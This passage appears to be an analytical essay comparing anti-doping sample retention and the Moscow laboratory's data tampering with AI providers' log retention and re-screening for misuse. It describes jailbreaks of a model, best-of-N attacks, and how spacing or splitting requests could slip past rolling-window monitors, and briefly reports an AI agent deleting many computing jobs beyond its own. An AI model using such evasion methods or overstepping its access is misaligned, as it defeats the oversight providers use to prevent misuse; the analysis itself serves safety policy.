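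Cost can also keep offline monitors from reading everything. For Anthropic's internal use of its models, ai.rud.is lists sampling rates from 100% for some traffic down to 0.02%. It also reports that the cyber incidents behind a higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that reads 1 record in 500 will miss about 499 of every 500 isolated incidents, however good it is. If the provider keeps the unread records, it can screen them later if it has a reason to.

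In 2026, Anthropic searched its stored records for tests in which its own models had reached the open internet. A review prompted by events at OpenAI covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models hacked real websites (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, then asked whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity tests in which models had reached the internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The search covered model behaviour in tests, not misuse by customers, but it shows that a company can scan several times as many records as in the worked example.

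### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the general-use version of Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had extra safeguards against cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

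Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

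Anthropic does not say in this post, or in a later one on the safeguards, whether it ran the new classifier over the conversations from 9 to 12 June. It says only that some of Fable 5's defences involve analysing patterns of misuse retroactively, and that offline monitoring is one of its safeguards. The new classifier arrived within 18 days of the suspension, so it could have been used on logs kept for a month.

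A re-screen would probably have found little of importance. Although *r* would have been very high for this one technique, Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The new classifier would also have raised many false alarms, because it flags innocent coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls the extra caution a safety margin. During a live conversation, a false alarm on Fable 5 sends the user's request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, and this is a minor annoyance. In a re-screen, a false alarm may require someone to read a stranger's conversation. A provider would therefore want a higher threshold for re-screening than for live blocking, even with the same classifier.

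A newer classifier can be less strict than an earlier one. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to allow a wider range of beneficial work, while checking that it still generally responded to harmful material. A provider that re-screened its logs with only the current version could miss conversations that an earlier version would have flagged.

Providers and outsiders may also disagree about what counts as a miss. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. If the provider's definition is too narrow, re-screening old logs will miss the same conversations that the first screening missed.

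### The contractor chats without biology filters

In the second case, Anthropic did go back over the stored conversations. The company pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but the raw transcripts survived.

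Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. No classifier had screened these conversations before, so this was a late first screening rather than a re-screening. In the formula, *s* was zero and *r* was the sensitivity of Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same system, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to test its safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

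Sonnet 5 raised about 1 flag for every 110,000 exchanges, which was few enough for people to handle. A false positive rate of 0.01% per exchange, as in the worked example, would have produced more than ten times as many. But a low flag rate can also mean that the detector missed a lot, and the published figures do not include Sonnet 5's sensitivity. Anthropic could estimate it from the red-teaming transcripts by counting how many deliberate attempts to get dangerous answers Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

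The sensitivity determines how reassuring the result is. If Sonnet 5 caught 90% of harmful conversations and there were two, it had only a 1% chance of missing both. If it caught half and there were three, it would have missed all three about one time in eight. Someone who split a project into innocent-looking questions would have been harder to catch, because the review looked for messages with harmful content.

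The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. If those came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and five of the 378 were real misuse, the sample would have missed all five about two times in three.

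Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low. The review found no attacker, but it was useful because it let the company correct a published safety claim.

The review was possible only because the transcripts had been kept, even though the flags had not. ai.rud.is describes another incident, in which an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it had no monitoring record of the agent's activity, so it cannot check.

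### How stored text differs from stored urine

A provider can re-screen stored conversations whenever it improves a classifier or learns of a new jailbreak, because screening does not use them up. It therefore has no reason to save them for one final test, the way the IOC saved its urine samples.

Piet and colleagues mention detectors that examine a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Ordinary logs do not contain these numbers, so a provider would have to run each old conversation through the model again and record them. The model would only have to read the existing answers, not generate new ones, but this still takes computing power. The provider would also need to have kept the original model or adapt the detector to a newer one.

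Stored text has no equivalent of the B sample. A second copy held by someone else would help to show whether the provider had altered the first, but not whether the provider had interpreted the text correctly. Meaningful confirmation would have to come from a different detector or a human reader, preferably one who had not seen the first verdict.

The assessed severity of an old conversation can also change. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that compares what the attacker gained with the tools available at the time of assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before other tools could would have been severe, whereas the same result today would score zero. Using the current baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix now, but a provider that judged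 old logs by it would underrate conversations that were dangerous when they took place.

### What a provider can do with a late find

A late find is most valuable if it stops a campaign that is still going on. In a case described earlier, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. If a provider re-screened its logs every 30 days, a re-screen would have a 70% chance of falling within a three-week campaign, and when it did, about half of the campaign would already be over on average. A weekly re-screen would always fall within the campaign, on average three or four days after it began. Even then, the new classifier has to recognise the attack, and the provider has to act on the flag quickly.

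Improving the detector takes fewer finds, and they can come more slowly. Since a language model can turn one observed jailbreak into many training examples, even the 5 finds from the riskiest logs could be useful if they revealed a new technique. The provider does not need to know who the user was, so it could remove names and account details before training on the conversation. False alarms are useful too, because they show which innocent requests the classifier wrongly flags.

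Punishment needs the strongest evidence, and re-screening is poorly suited to providing it. In the worked example, only 1 flag in 1,000 was correct, so a provider could not fairly close accounts without carefully reviewing each case. A stricter classifier may also flag requests that were allowed at the time. For example, a user flagged by the new Fable 5 classifier for debugging code in June would have broken no rule.

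Olympic retesting, by contrast, has correcting the results and punishing the athlete as central aims, and the result of a 2008 race still matters in 2016. An account that someone used for a week and abandoned is worth little to them, so closing it months later would be a mild punishment. The contractors were easier to hold responsible, because vendors had hired them and presumably knew their names.

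## The Moscow laboratory: when the keeper of the evidence falsified it

Retesting and re-screening assume that nobody has altered the stored evidence. Russia's only WADA-accredited laboratory, in Moscow, hid doping by the athletes it tested, and when investigators later asked for its records, somebody altered them. In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, described the cover-up to the *New York Times*, and WADA appointed the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to check his account. McLaren published his findings in two parts, in July and December, as *The Independent Person Report* (2016).

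### How positive results disappeared

McLaren's full July report describes how the Moscow scheme identified the athletes behind anonymous samples. When a first screen suggested a banned drug, laboratory staff paused the analysis and sent the bottle number to a go-between. The Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, looked up the athlete's name, and the deputy sports minister, Yuri Nagornykh, sent back one of two orders. "Quarantine" meant the laboratory should finish the analysis as usual. "Save" meant it should end the analysis, report a negative result to WADA and change its own database to match.

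McLaren catalogued 643 positive screens from 2012 to 2015, which he considered a minimum because he could not access the laboratory's database. He found orders on how to handle 577 of them. The orders gave a "save" to more than half of the Russian athletes' samples and sent 88% of the foreign athletes' samples to quarantine.

The laboratory entered the false result from the start, so an outsider reading the official results would have seen nothing wrong. Retests of samples from the London Games provided one of the few outside checks. Two athletes who failed those retests also appear, with the same drugs, on a Moscow list of tests from just before the Games.

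### The swaps at Sochi

Foreign specialists worked in the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, so the staff could not simply falsify results and instead replaced the urine. Athletes on a protected list had supplied clean urine in advance, and at the Games they sent in the numbers on their sample bottles. Around midnight, an employee passed those bottles from the secure area to the next room through a hole in the wall. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took away the B bottles, which have tamper-evident caps, and brought them back open within about two hours. Rodchenkov's team poured in the clean urine and added salt or water to match the density recorded on the athlete's form. No Russian sample tested positive at the Games. The B samples gave no protection because they were kept in the same building as the A samples.

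The bottles later went to a laboratory in Lausanne, where McLaren could access them. A toolmark expert showed that he could remove the caps without visible damage, but that this left microscopic scratches inside. He found such scratches on all 11 Sochi bottles he examined for the July report. A London laboratory found that 6 of 40 samples contained more salt than a healthy person could produce. By December, McLaren's investigation had also found male DNA in samples from two female ice hockey players.

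The 11 bottles all came from a group that McLaren already suspected, and the scratches alone might have had an innocent cause. An earlier attempt to collect evidence provided a better check. On 7 December 2014, WADA told the Moscow laboratory that it would collect the stored samples, and it arrived ten days later. In between, the laboratory destroyed many of its older samples (McLaren gives two figures, 8,000 and 1,417) and swapped the urine in some of the rest.

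Rodchenkov gave McLaren a list of 37 samples that had worried the laboratory. The expert examined 13 of the bottles without knowing which one Rodchenkov had said nobody had opened. He found scratches in every bottle except that one. If one bottle had lacked scratches by chance, the probability that it was the one Rodchenkov named would have been 1 in 13. DNA tests also showed three mismatches. Rodchenkov had helped to run the scheme and had his own reasons to blame others, so this blind test is stronger evidence than his word.

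### Two copies of one database

The Moscow laboratory tracked its work in a laboratory information management system, or LIMS. This database recorded the first screen of each sample and any confirmation test, and stored messages between staff. The testing instruments produced separate files containing the raw measurements behind the results.

In October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's records for samples from January 2012 to August 2015. The copy still contained positive first screens that the laboratory had never confirmed or reported, so the staff had evidently not falsified everything. A positive first screen is weak evidence, so WADA also wanted the raw data and the urine. Russia's Investigative Committee, a state body that investigates crimes, had sealed the laboratory and was keeping both.

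WADA had declared RUSADA non-compliant with the Code in 2015. In September 2018 it reinstated the agency on condition that WADA obtain the authentic data by the end of the year. WADA's experts finally copied more than 23 terabytes in January 2019 and obtained 2,262 samples in April.

By then the data had changed. The table combines the Sports Integrity Initiative's (2019) account of the 2016 deletions with later findings by the Court of Arbitration for Sport in *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*.

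| Date | Change to the laboratory's data |
|---|---|
| 21–25 July 2016, days after McLaren's first findings | Deletion of many files, including raw data, from 12 instrument computers and a server disk |
| 17 December 2018, the day WADA's team travelled to Moscow | Deletion of at least 450 database backups; overwriting of free disk space with zeros; formatting of a second disk |
| 1–9 January 2019 | Deletion of 19,982 files and folders |
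| 8 January 2019 | Replacement of the database with an older version |
| 16 January 2019, during WADA's copying | Formatting of a disk on another server |

On three of these days, somebody first set the computer's clock back to 2015, which gave new files old dates. On 8 January, the person returning the clock to the current date confused the day with the month and set it to 1 August 2019.

WADA (2017) had announced in November 2017 that it had a copy of the database, so whoever altered the original a year later could have known that a comparison was possible. The second copy helped expose the tampering but did not deter it.

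### How investigators proved the tampering

The clearest differences were in the staff messages. Compared with the whistleblower's copy, the 2019 version had 3 altered messages and 10 new ones, and 25 were missing. In one original message from July 2013, an employee named Evgeny Kudryavtsev told a colleague that he would soon hand something over. In the 2019 version of that message, the colleague wrote to Rodchenkov about making samples look dirty so that athletes would pay them. The changes made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist and removed evidence against Kudryavtsev, who had testified against him.

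RUSADA objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. This was a reasonable complaint, because WADA had withheld some of the files to protect its source. But CAS found that traces on the 2019 disks were enough to prove the three alterations:

- The altered messages had identification numbers that were out of order with their dates.
- A deleted log, which WADA's experts recovered from the disk, still contained the original wording.
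- One forged text was too long for the space the original had occupied, so the database had split it between two places. The experts found no other split like it.
- Modification times placed the edits between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019.

The recovered wording also matched the whistleblower's copy, which WADA had obtained more than a year before the edits. The panel therefore trusted the copy on the other 35 messages. When asked, an expert for RUSADA could not offer any other explanation for the match.

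WADA's experts compared recovered backups from 6 and 9 January and found that somebody had also changed test results, lowering one athlete's testosterone ratio to a level that would not raise suspicion and deleting another's positive result for furosemide, a diuretic.

The laboratory's system administrator said he was doing routine maintenance. Russian experts said he deleted the 450 backups to free space, but the disk was about 93% empty. He did not appear for cross-examination, reportedly because of pneumonia, and the panel gave his statement little weight.

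### The penalty and the reforms

WADA asked for a four-year ban on Russia at major events. In December 2020 CAS reduced it to two years, which covered the Tokyo and Beijing Olympics. Russians could still compete, but not under their flag. A leading American official called the reduction a catastrophic blow to clean athletes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Banned for Two Years in Landmark CAS Ruling* (2020).

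WADA never accused RUSADA of altering the data, and the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory at the time. The case relied on a compliance standard that took effect in April 2018, under which a national agency is responsible for a failure even if somebody else caused it. The panel agreed with WADA that the system would otherwise be ineffective, since any government willing to interfere could shield its agency from the consequences.

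But the penalty also falls on people who did nothing wrong. One group of athletes cited a ten-year-old skateboarder who hoped to qualify for the Tokyo Olympics and had been a small child when the laboratory was hiding positive tests. The panel replied that the measures were not a punishment of the athletes, but that legal distinction would have done little to console him.

WADA's compliance committee also recommended conditions for RUSADA's return, including operational independence, help prosecuting the hidden cases and repayment of investigation costs, according to WADA (2021). RUSADA was still non-compliant in spring 2026, as Swimming World's *Seven Russian Swimmers Among 300 Sanctioned from WADA Operation LIMS* reports. The compliance standard gives WADA no direct power over a ministry or a security service. The June 2026 proposal on host countries' agencies would not have been enough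 to prevent the swaps at Sochi, which took place inside the laboratory.

### Cases built from what was left

The surviving data had still led to 302 sanctions against 291 Russian athletes in 22 sports by 30 April 2026, with four cases pending, according to The Star's *Doping-Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026). Weightlifting accounted for 107 and athletics for 93.

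Prosecutors got the most from damaged records by combining them with other evidence. The Athletics Integrity Unit, which handles doping cases in athletics, won 66 cases by comparing the database with McLaren's evidence and retesting stored samples where that helped, according to the unit's *Howman* (2026). One case was against the runner Tatyana Tomashova, who had finished fourth in the 1,500 metres at London and moved up to a medal when others lost theirs. She then lost that medal because of evidence from the database.

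A case against four rowers shows how long this work can take. Moscow data indicated three steroids in samples they gave in June and July 2014. Two of these, trenbolone and oxandrolone, were in the mixture that Rodchenkov says he designed for Russian athletes. *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* reports that the International Testing Agency notified the rowers on 13 April 2021 and that CAS decided the case exactly five years later. Three rowers received bans of two years and three months, but these were counted from the notice and had expired in July 2023. The fourth received no ban. The decision's only remaining effect was to disqualify all four rowers' results from mid-2014 to the end of 2015.

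Many other cases were lost. WADA's investigators picked out the 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples. Inside the Games reported that tampering had damaged 145 of those cases, although a source close to WADA thought some could be saved. In May 2023, WADA counted 203 athletes sanctioned, 73 charged and 182 cases under investigation. Comparing those figures with the 2026 total suggests that about 150 cases ended without a sanction. Some of those athletes may have been innocent, but the deletions make it impossible to know how many.

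### Who should hold an AI provider's records

An AI provider often has the only complete copy of its logs. There appears to be no public case of a provider falsifying them. A provider has little reason to protect a stranger who misused its model, but it has a motive to hide its own failures, such as a safeguard that did not run. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its screening of contractor chats, but outsiders had to trust its account of what the transcripts contained.

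The provider could protect its logs inexpensively by depositing a cryptographic hash of each day's logs with an outside body. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the string. The outside body could therefore detect a later edit without reading anyone's conversations. Daily hashes of the Moscow database would have exposed the edits of 2018 and 2019 even if no whistleblower had come forward. But they could not have restored the deleted files, and they would not have revealed the "save" orders, because those results were false when the laboratory first recorded them.

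Catching false entries takes evidence that the record-keeper does not control. In Moscow, that evidence came from urine stored abroad and from insiders who disclosed the fraud. An outside auditor of an AI provider could create such evidence by using ordinary-looking accounts to send prompts that clearly break the rules, then checking whether those prompts appear in the logs and in the provider's count of flagged conversations. The test would work only if the provider's staff did not know which prompts were the auditor's.

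The Moscow laboratory had ten days to prepare for WADA's visit in 2014, and the Investigative Committee controlled the data for more than two years before WADA copied it. An auditor who asks for logs only after a suspicion arises gives the provider a similar opportunity to alter them. Copying every log to an outside body as it is created would remove that opportunity, but private conversations could then leak from a second place. Hashes and outside copies are of little use when the provider never has the logs, for example because a customer under suspicion keeps them.

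## How long model logs are kept, and by whom

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether a provider has to hold its business customers' logs to detect misuse. The dispute concerned customers with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. Both companies already stored most other users' conversations. By late November, each had a system that let zero-retention customers hold the records themselves while software searched them for misuse.

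### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June, the day it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the data stays with the cloud company. Older models kept their existing terms, and a customer could turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off elsewhere.

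Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A classifier that judges each request alone can't detect the repetition, but anyone who compared the requests would notice it.

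Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Anthropic also predicted that customers would dislike its retention requirement and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced its zero-retention alternative a week later.

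By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot change. Eligible customers can also add their own encryption keys.

Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. On consumer plans, Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven (*How long do you store my data?*).

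Anthropic keeps the safety classifier's results even for customers with zero data retention. A series of these results could work like an athlete's biological passport for the account. But nobody can re-screen the traffic without the conversations, so if the old classifier judged an attack harmless, the attack stays recorded as harmless.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for finding patterns across conversations without letting staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

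Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarises OpenAI's guide for customers who install the system. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives the following steps:

1. A misuse classifier refers an interaction for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, with a 30-day expiry. The customer must not set the storage to delete them sooner.
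3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored file, but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the file.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
5. If they identify a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

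The ban on human review has one exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material and has staff check them, because US law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI also has two stricter arrangements, which it can impose on particular customers for particular models. In the first, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. The second, called Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and lets its staff read them, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

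OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September. The technical white paper it had promised for that month has also appeared, since OpenAI's developer documentation now cites an appendix to it. To use the system, customers still need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and must set up the storage.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 customers, including large US banks. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to businesses' difficulty using the models with sensitive information under the June rule. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the *Wall Street Journal* had interpreted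 OpenAI's preview as a bid for those same customers.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details or keys.

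When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security staff have to look up the conversations in their own storage (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read those conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself.

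Customers can choose independently whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. The Stack reports that customers who store the data themselves set their own retention policies. Such a customer could therefore keep its logs long enough to check them with a detector developed later, but it would have to pay for the storage.

The customer-storage option became available in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported it on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Pogorelec describes it as a public beta for eligible organisations, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come.

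The June rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, the newest two added on 9 November, and gives a minimum retention of 30 days. But eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention in their internal applications while they wait for the new system. This exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August claim that retention was essential. The approved customers are probably less likely than others to attack anyone, but someone could still steal their keys. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still cover these customers' traffic, and the company can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

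In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic originally wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position with a new system that also lets the customer hold the case.

### What a retention window allows

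If a provider builds a new detector 60 days after an attack, logs kept for only 30 days will no longer include it. The ten-year limit for doping samples is about 120 times as long as that 30-day period.

| Record | Holder | Retention window | Available after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's stored sample | Anti-doping body | Up to 10 years | Usually |
| OpenAI's standard API logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Usually not |
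| Ordinary conversations with Anthropic's covered models | Anthropic or a cloud company | At least 30 days | Usually not |
| Interactions selected by Private Safety Processing | Customer | 30 days | Usually not |
| Consumer conversations flagged by Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 2 years | Usually |
| Classifier scores for those conversations | Anthropic | Up to 7 years | Scores only |

A 30-day limit would have ruined the THG investigation, because the UCLA laboratory would have had to discard the June championship samples in July, about two months before it reported the positive tests. Similarly, if Anthropic had deleted its contractors' chats after 30 days, only about 12 million of the 133 million unscreened exchanges would have been left to review.

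The two fields also differ in what they keep longest. Olympic officials store samples that tested negative, whereas Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and normally deletes the rest after about a month. Keeping flagged conversations longer helps build a case against a known offender, but re-screening depends on having the conversations that the classifier did not flag.

Private Safety Processing leaves even fewer logs to search, because it stores only the interactions that its classifier refers or its sampling rule selects. Suppose the sampling rule picks 1% of the interactions that the classifier does not refer. The new classifier in the earlier re-screening example, which found 10 harmful conversations among 100 million, would then find an average of 0.1. If an attacker split a task into 40 innocent-looking requests, there would be only about a 6% chance that two or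 more of them were stored. OpenAI could improve these odds by setting the classifier to refer anything slightly suspicious, since a referral does not interrupt the user. Anthropic's system has an advantage here if customers store all their traffic.

How long a log should last depends on how quickly new detectors arrive. As a simple model, suppose that on any day after an attack there is the same small chance that someone builds a detector for it, and that this takes *m* days on average. If the provider keeps logs for *R* days, the share of attacks still in the log when their detector arrives is

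1 − e^(−*R*/*m*).

| Retention window | Data stored, relative to 30 days | Attacks still in the log if detectors take 60 days on average | Attacks still in the log if detectors take 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 39% | 4% |
| 90 days | 3 | 78% | 12% |
| 1 year | 12 | over 99% | 39% |
| 10 years | 122 | nearly 100% | 99% |

If detectors take about two months, keeping logs for 90 days instead of 30 doubles the share of attacks a provider can still find, but keeping them for ten years instead of one adds almost nothing. Sport is closer to the last column because the long-term steroid tests took years to develop. AI providers can update a classifier within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak, but they may not find it until long after its first use, and nobody has published how long that delay usually is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards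 lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a meaningful period but never explains why 30 days is the right number.

The length of the rolling window also matters, and Anthropic has not disclosed it. Suppose the monitoring software raises an alert when it finds five related requests within one window. An attacker who needs 40 can send four, wait for the window to pass and send four more. Sending all 40 this way takes about nine weeks with a seven-day window, about nine months with a 30-day window and nine years with a one-year window. A spy who wants to break into 30 organisations this month cannot wait that long, but someone slowly collecting answers about a pathogen might.

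### When the customer is the offender

Leaving the logs with the customer works best when an outsider has stolen the customer's key, because the customer then has good reason to act on an alert. It can also work well against a dishonest employee, because the customer can identify and question that person more easily than the provider could.

It works less well if the dishonest employee belongs to the security team or can delete the stored files. OpenAI's index would show that a file should exist, so its absence would be suspicious. But knowing that the file was missing would not recover it, as with the data somebody deleted in Moscow.

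The hardest case is a customer that is itself the offender, such as a company set up to resell access or to train a rival model. Under its system, OpenAI would learn the alert's category and severity and could close the account, but it could not read the conversations to check whether the alert was right. An honest customer might offer them on appeal, but a law firm might have to refuse because they were privileged, so a refusal would be weak evidence of misuse. In anti-doping, by contrast, refusing to give a sample is itself a violation.

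Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, and the company's announcement mentions no parallel alert to Anthropic. A dishonest customer could therefore be the first to learn which of its activities were flagged. Anthropic's main protections against such a customer are its choice of eligible customers and its real-time classifiers, which judge requests one at a time.

False alarms make this worse. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still help confirm real misuse and clear innocent users. In the earlier example of re-screening only the riskiest logs, 1 flag in 21 was correct. A dishonest customer's reviewers would clear that flag along with the 20 false alarms, instead of acting on it as an honest customer's would.

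OpenAI can use Safety Retention to investigate a suspicious customer, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. The notice gives an offender time to stop or move elsewhere. Doping testers avoid this problem by arriving unannounced. OpenAI may also be unable to retrieve conversations from before Safety Retention began.

When customers hold the logs, it is also harder to learn from an attack. According to Pogorelec, the conversations covered by Anthropic's system are not used to train classifiers. If a customer finds a new jailbreak in its logs, other customers benefit only if that customer reports it.

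*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses two technical measures that could make these systems more trustworthy. In confidential computing, a processor protects data even from the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software the machine is running. Together, they could assure a customer that only the agreed detector reads its logs. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates matter especially for re-screening, since each new classifier is another program that the customer has to trust with its old conversations.

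### The case against keeping logs longer

Data-protection law limits how long a provider can keep logs. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' privacy terms, explains that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. A provider can defend a 30-day log by pointing to campaigns that lasted several weeks, but it would have much more trouble justifying a ten-year log for use with detectors that nobody has invented. ConductAtlas also notes that OpenAI does not define its safety exception in detail, which may leave business customers unsure what to tell regulators.

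Anthropic's customers told it that letting one more company hold their data would mean notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. The information often belongs to a client or patient who has never dealt with the AI provider and had no chance to object.

Athletes must accept testing to compete, so their consent isn't entirely free, but it covers a fairly narrow test. The laboratory looks for signs of doping in a sample identified by a number rather than a name. A model log, by contrast, may contain a diagnosis, an unpublished invention or a worry that the user has told nobody else about. Removing the user's name may not hide who wrote it, because the text itself can identify the writer. Misuse detection is also more intrusive than a urine test, because a classifier has to read innocent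 conversations to find the harmful ones.

Stored data can leak, and the amount at risk grows with the retention window. At constant traffic, a thief who copied a ten-year log would get about 120 times as many conversations as one who copied a 30-day log. People with legitimate access can also abuse the data. The Next Web reports that in August the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention window to seven days, after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

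Courts can also require providers to keep logs they have promised to delete. The news digest *OpenAI Retention And Safety Pressures* (2026) describes a court order that required OpenAI to keep all its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, amid the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against the company. OpenAI objected that indefinite retention raised privacy, security and regulatory concerns. The order affected users who had no part in the lawsuit. Any log that a provider keeps for safety could become evidence in a similar way.

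The providers' replies mostly concern who can read the data. Anthropic says it restricts access and has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. OpenAI says its staff cannot see the content even when its systems flag it. Having customers keep the logs answers more of the objections, because a provider cannot leak or surrender a log it doesn't have. But the log still exists, and a thief or a court could seek it from the customer instead. Convective points out that a customer that believes it has zero retention may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted conversations, which its own security and retention policies have to cover.

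A provider could reduce the conflict by keeping only the riskiest logs for longer. In the earlier example, the riskiest 1% of logs contained half of the harmful conversations that the old classifier had missed. If a provider kept everything for 30 days and that 1% for a year, it would store about 11% more data than if it kept everything for just 30 days. Keeping the 1% for ten years would slightly more than double the total. But most of the people in that 1% would still be innocent, and they would have a stronger privacy complaint than anyone else.

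## Doping sanctions and whether they deter

Keeping samples or logs for longer helps catch offenders, but it prevents offences only if people expect to be caught and have something to lose. Professional athletes have a great deal to lose, because a ban under the World Anti-Doping Code applies in every sport and country that follows the Code, so they cannot simply switch sport or country to keep competing.

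### Bans and lost results

Under the 2021 Code (reprinted in Staatscourant, 2020), the standard ban for a drug such as EPO or an anabolic steroid is four years, or two if the athlete proves that the violation was not intentional. For specified substances, which WADA considers more likely to have an innocent explanation, the ban is two years, or four if the authorities prove intent. Intent includes knowingly running a significant risk of breaking the rules.

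A repeat offender faces a longer ban. Someone who has served a two-year ban and then commits a violation that carries four years for a first offender gets six to eight years, and a third violation usually means a ban for life.

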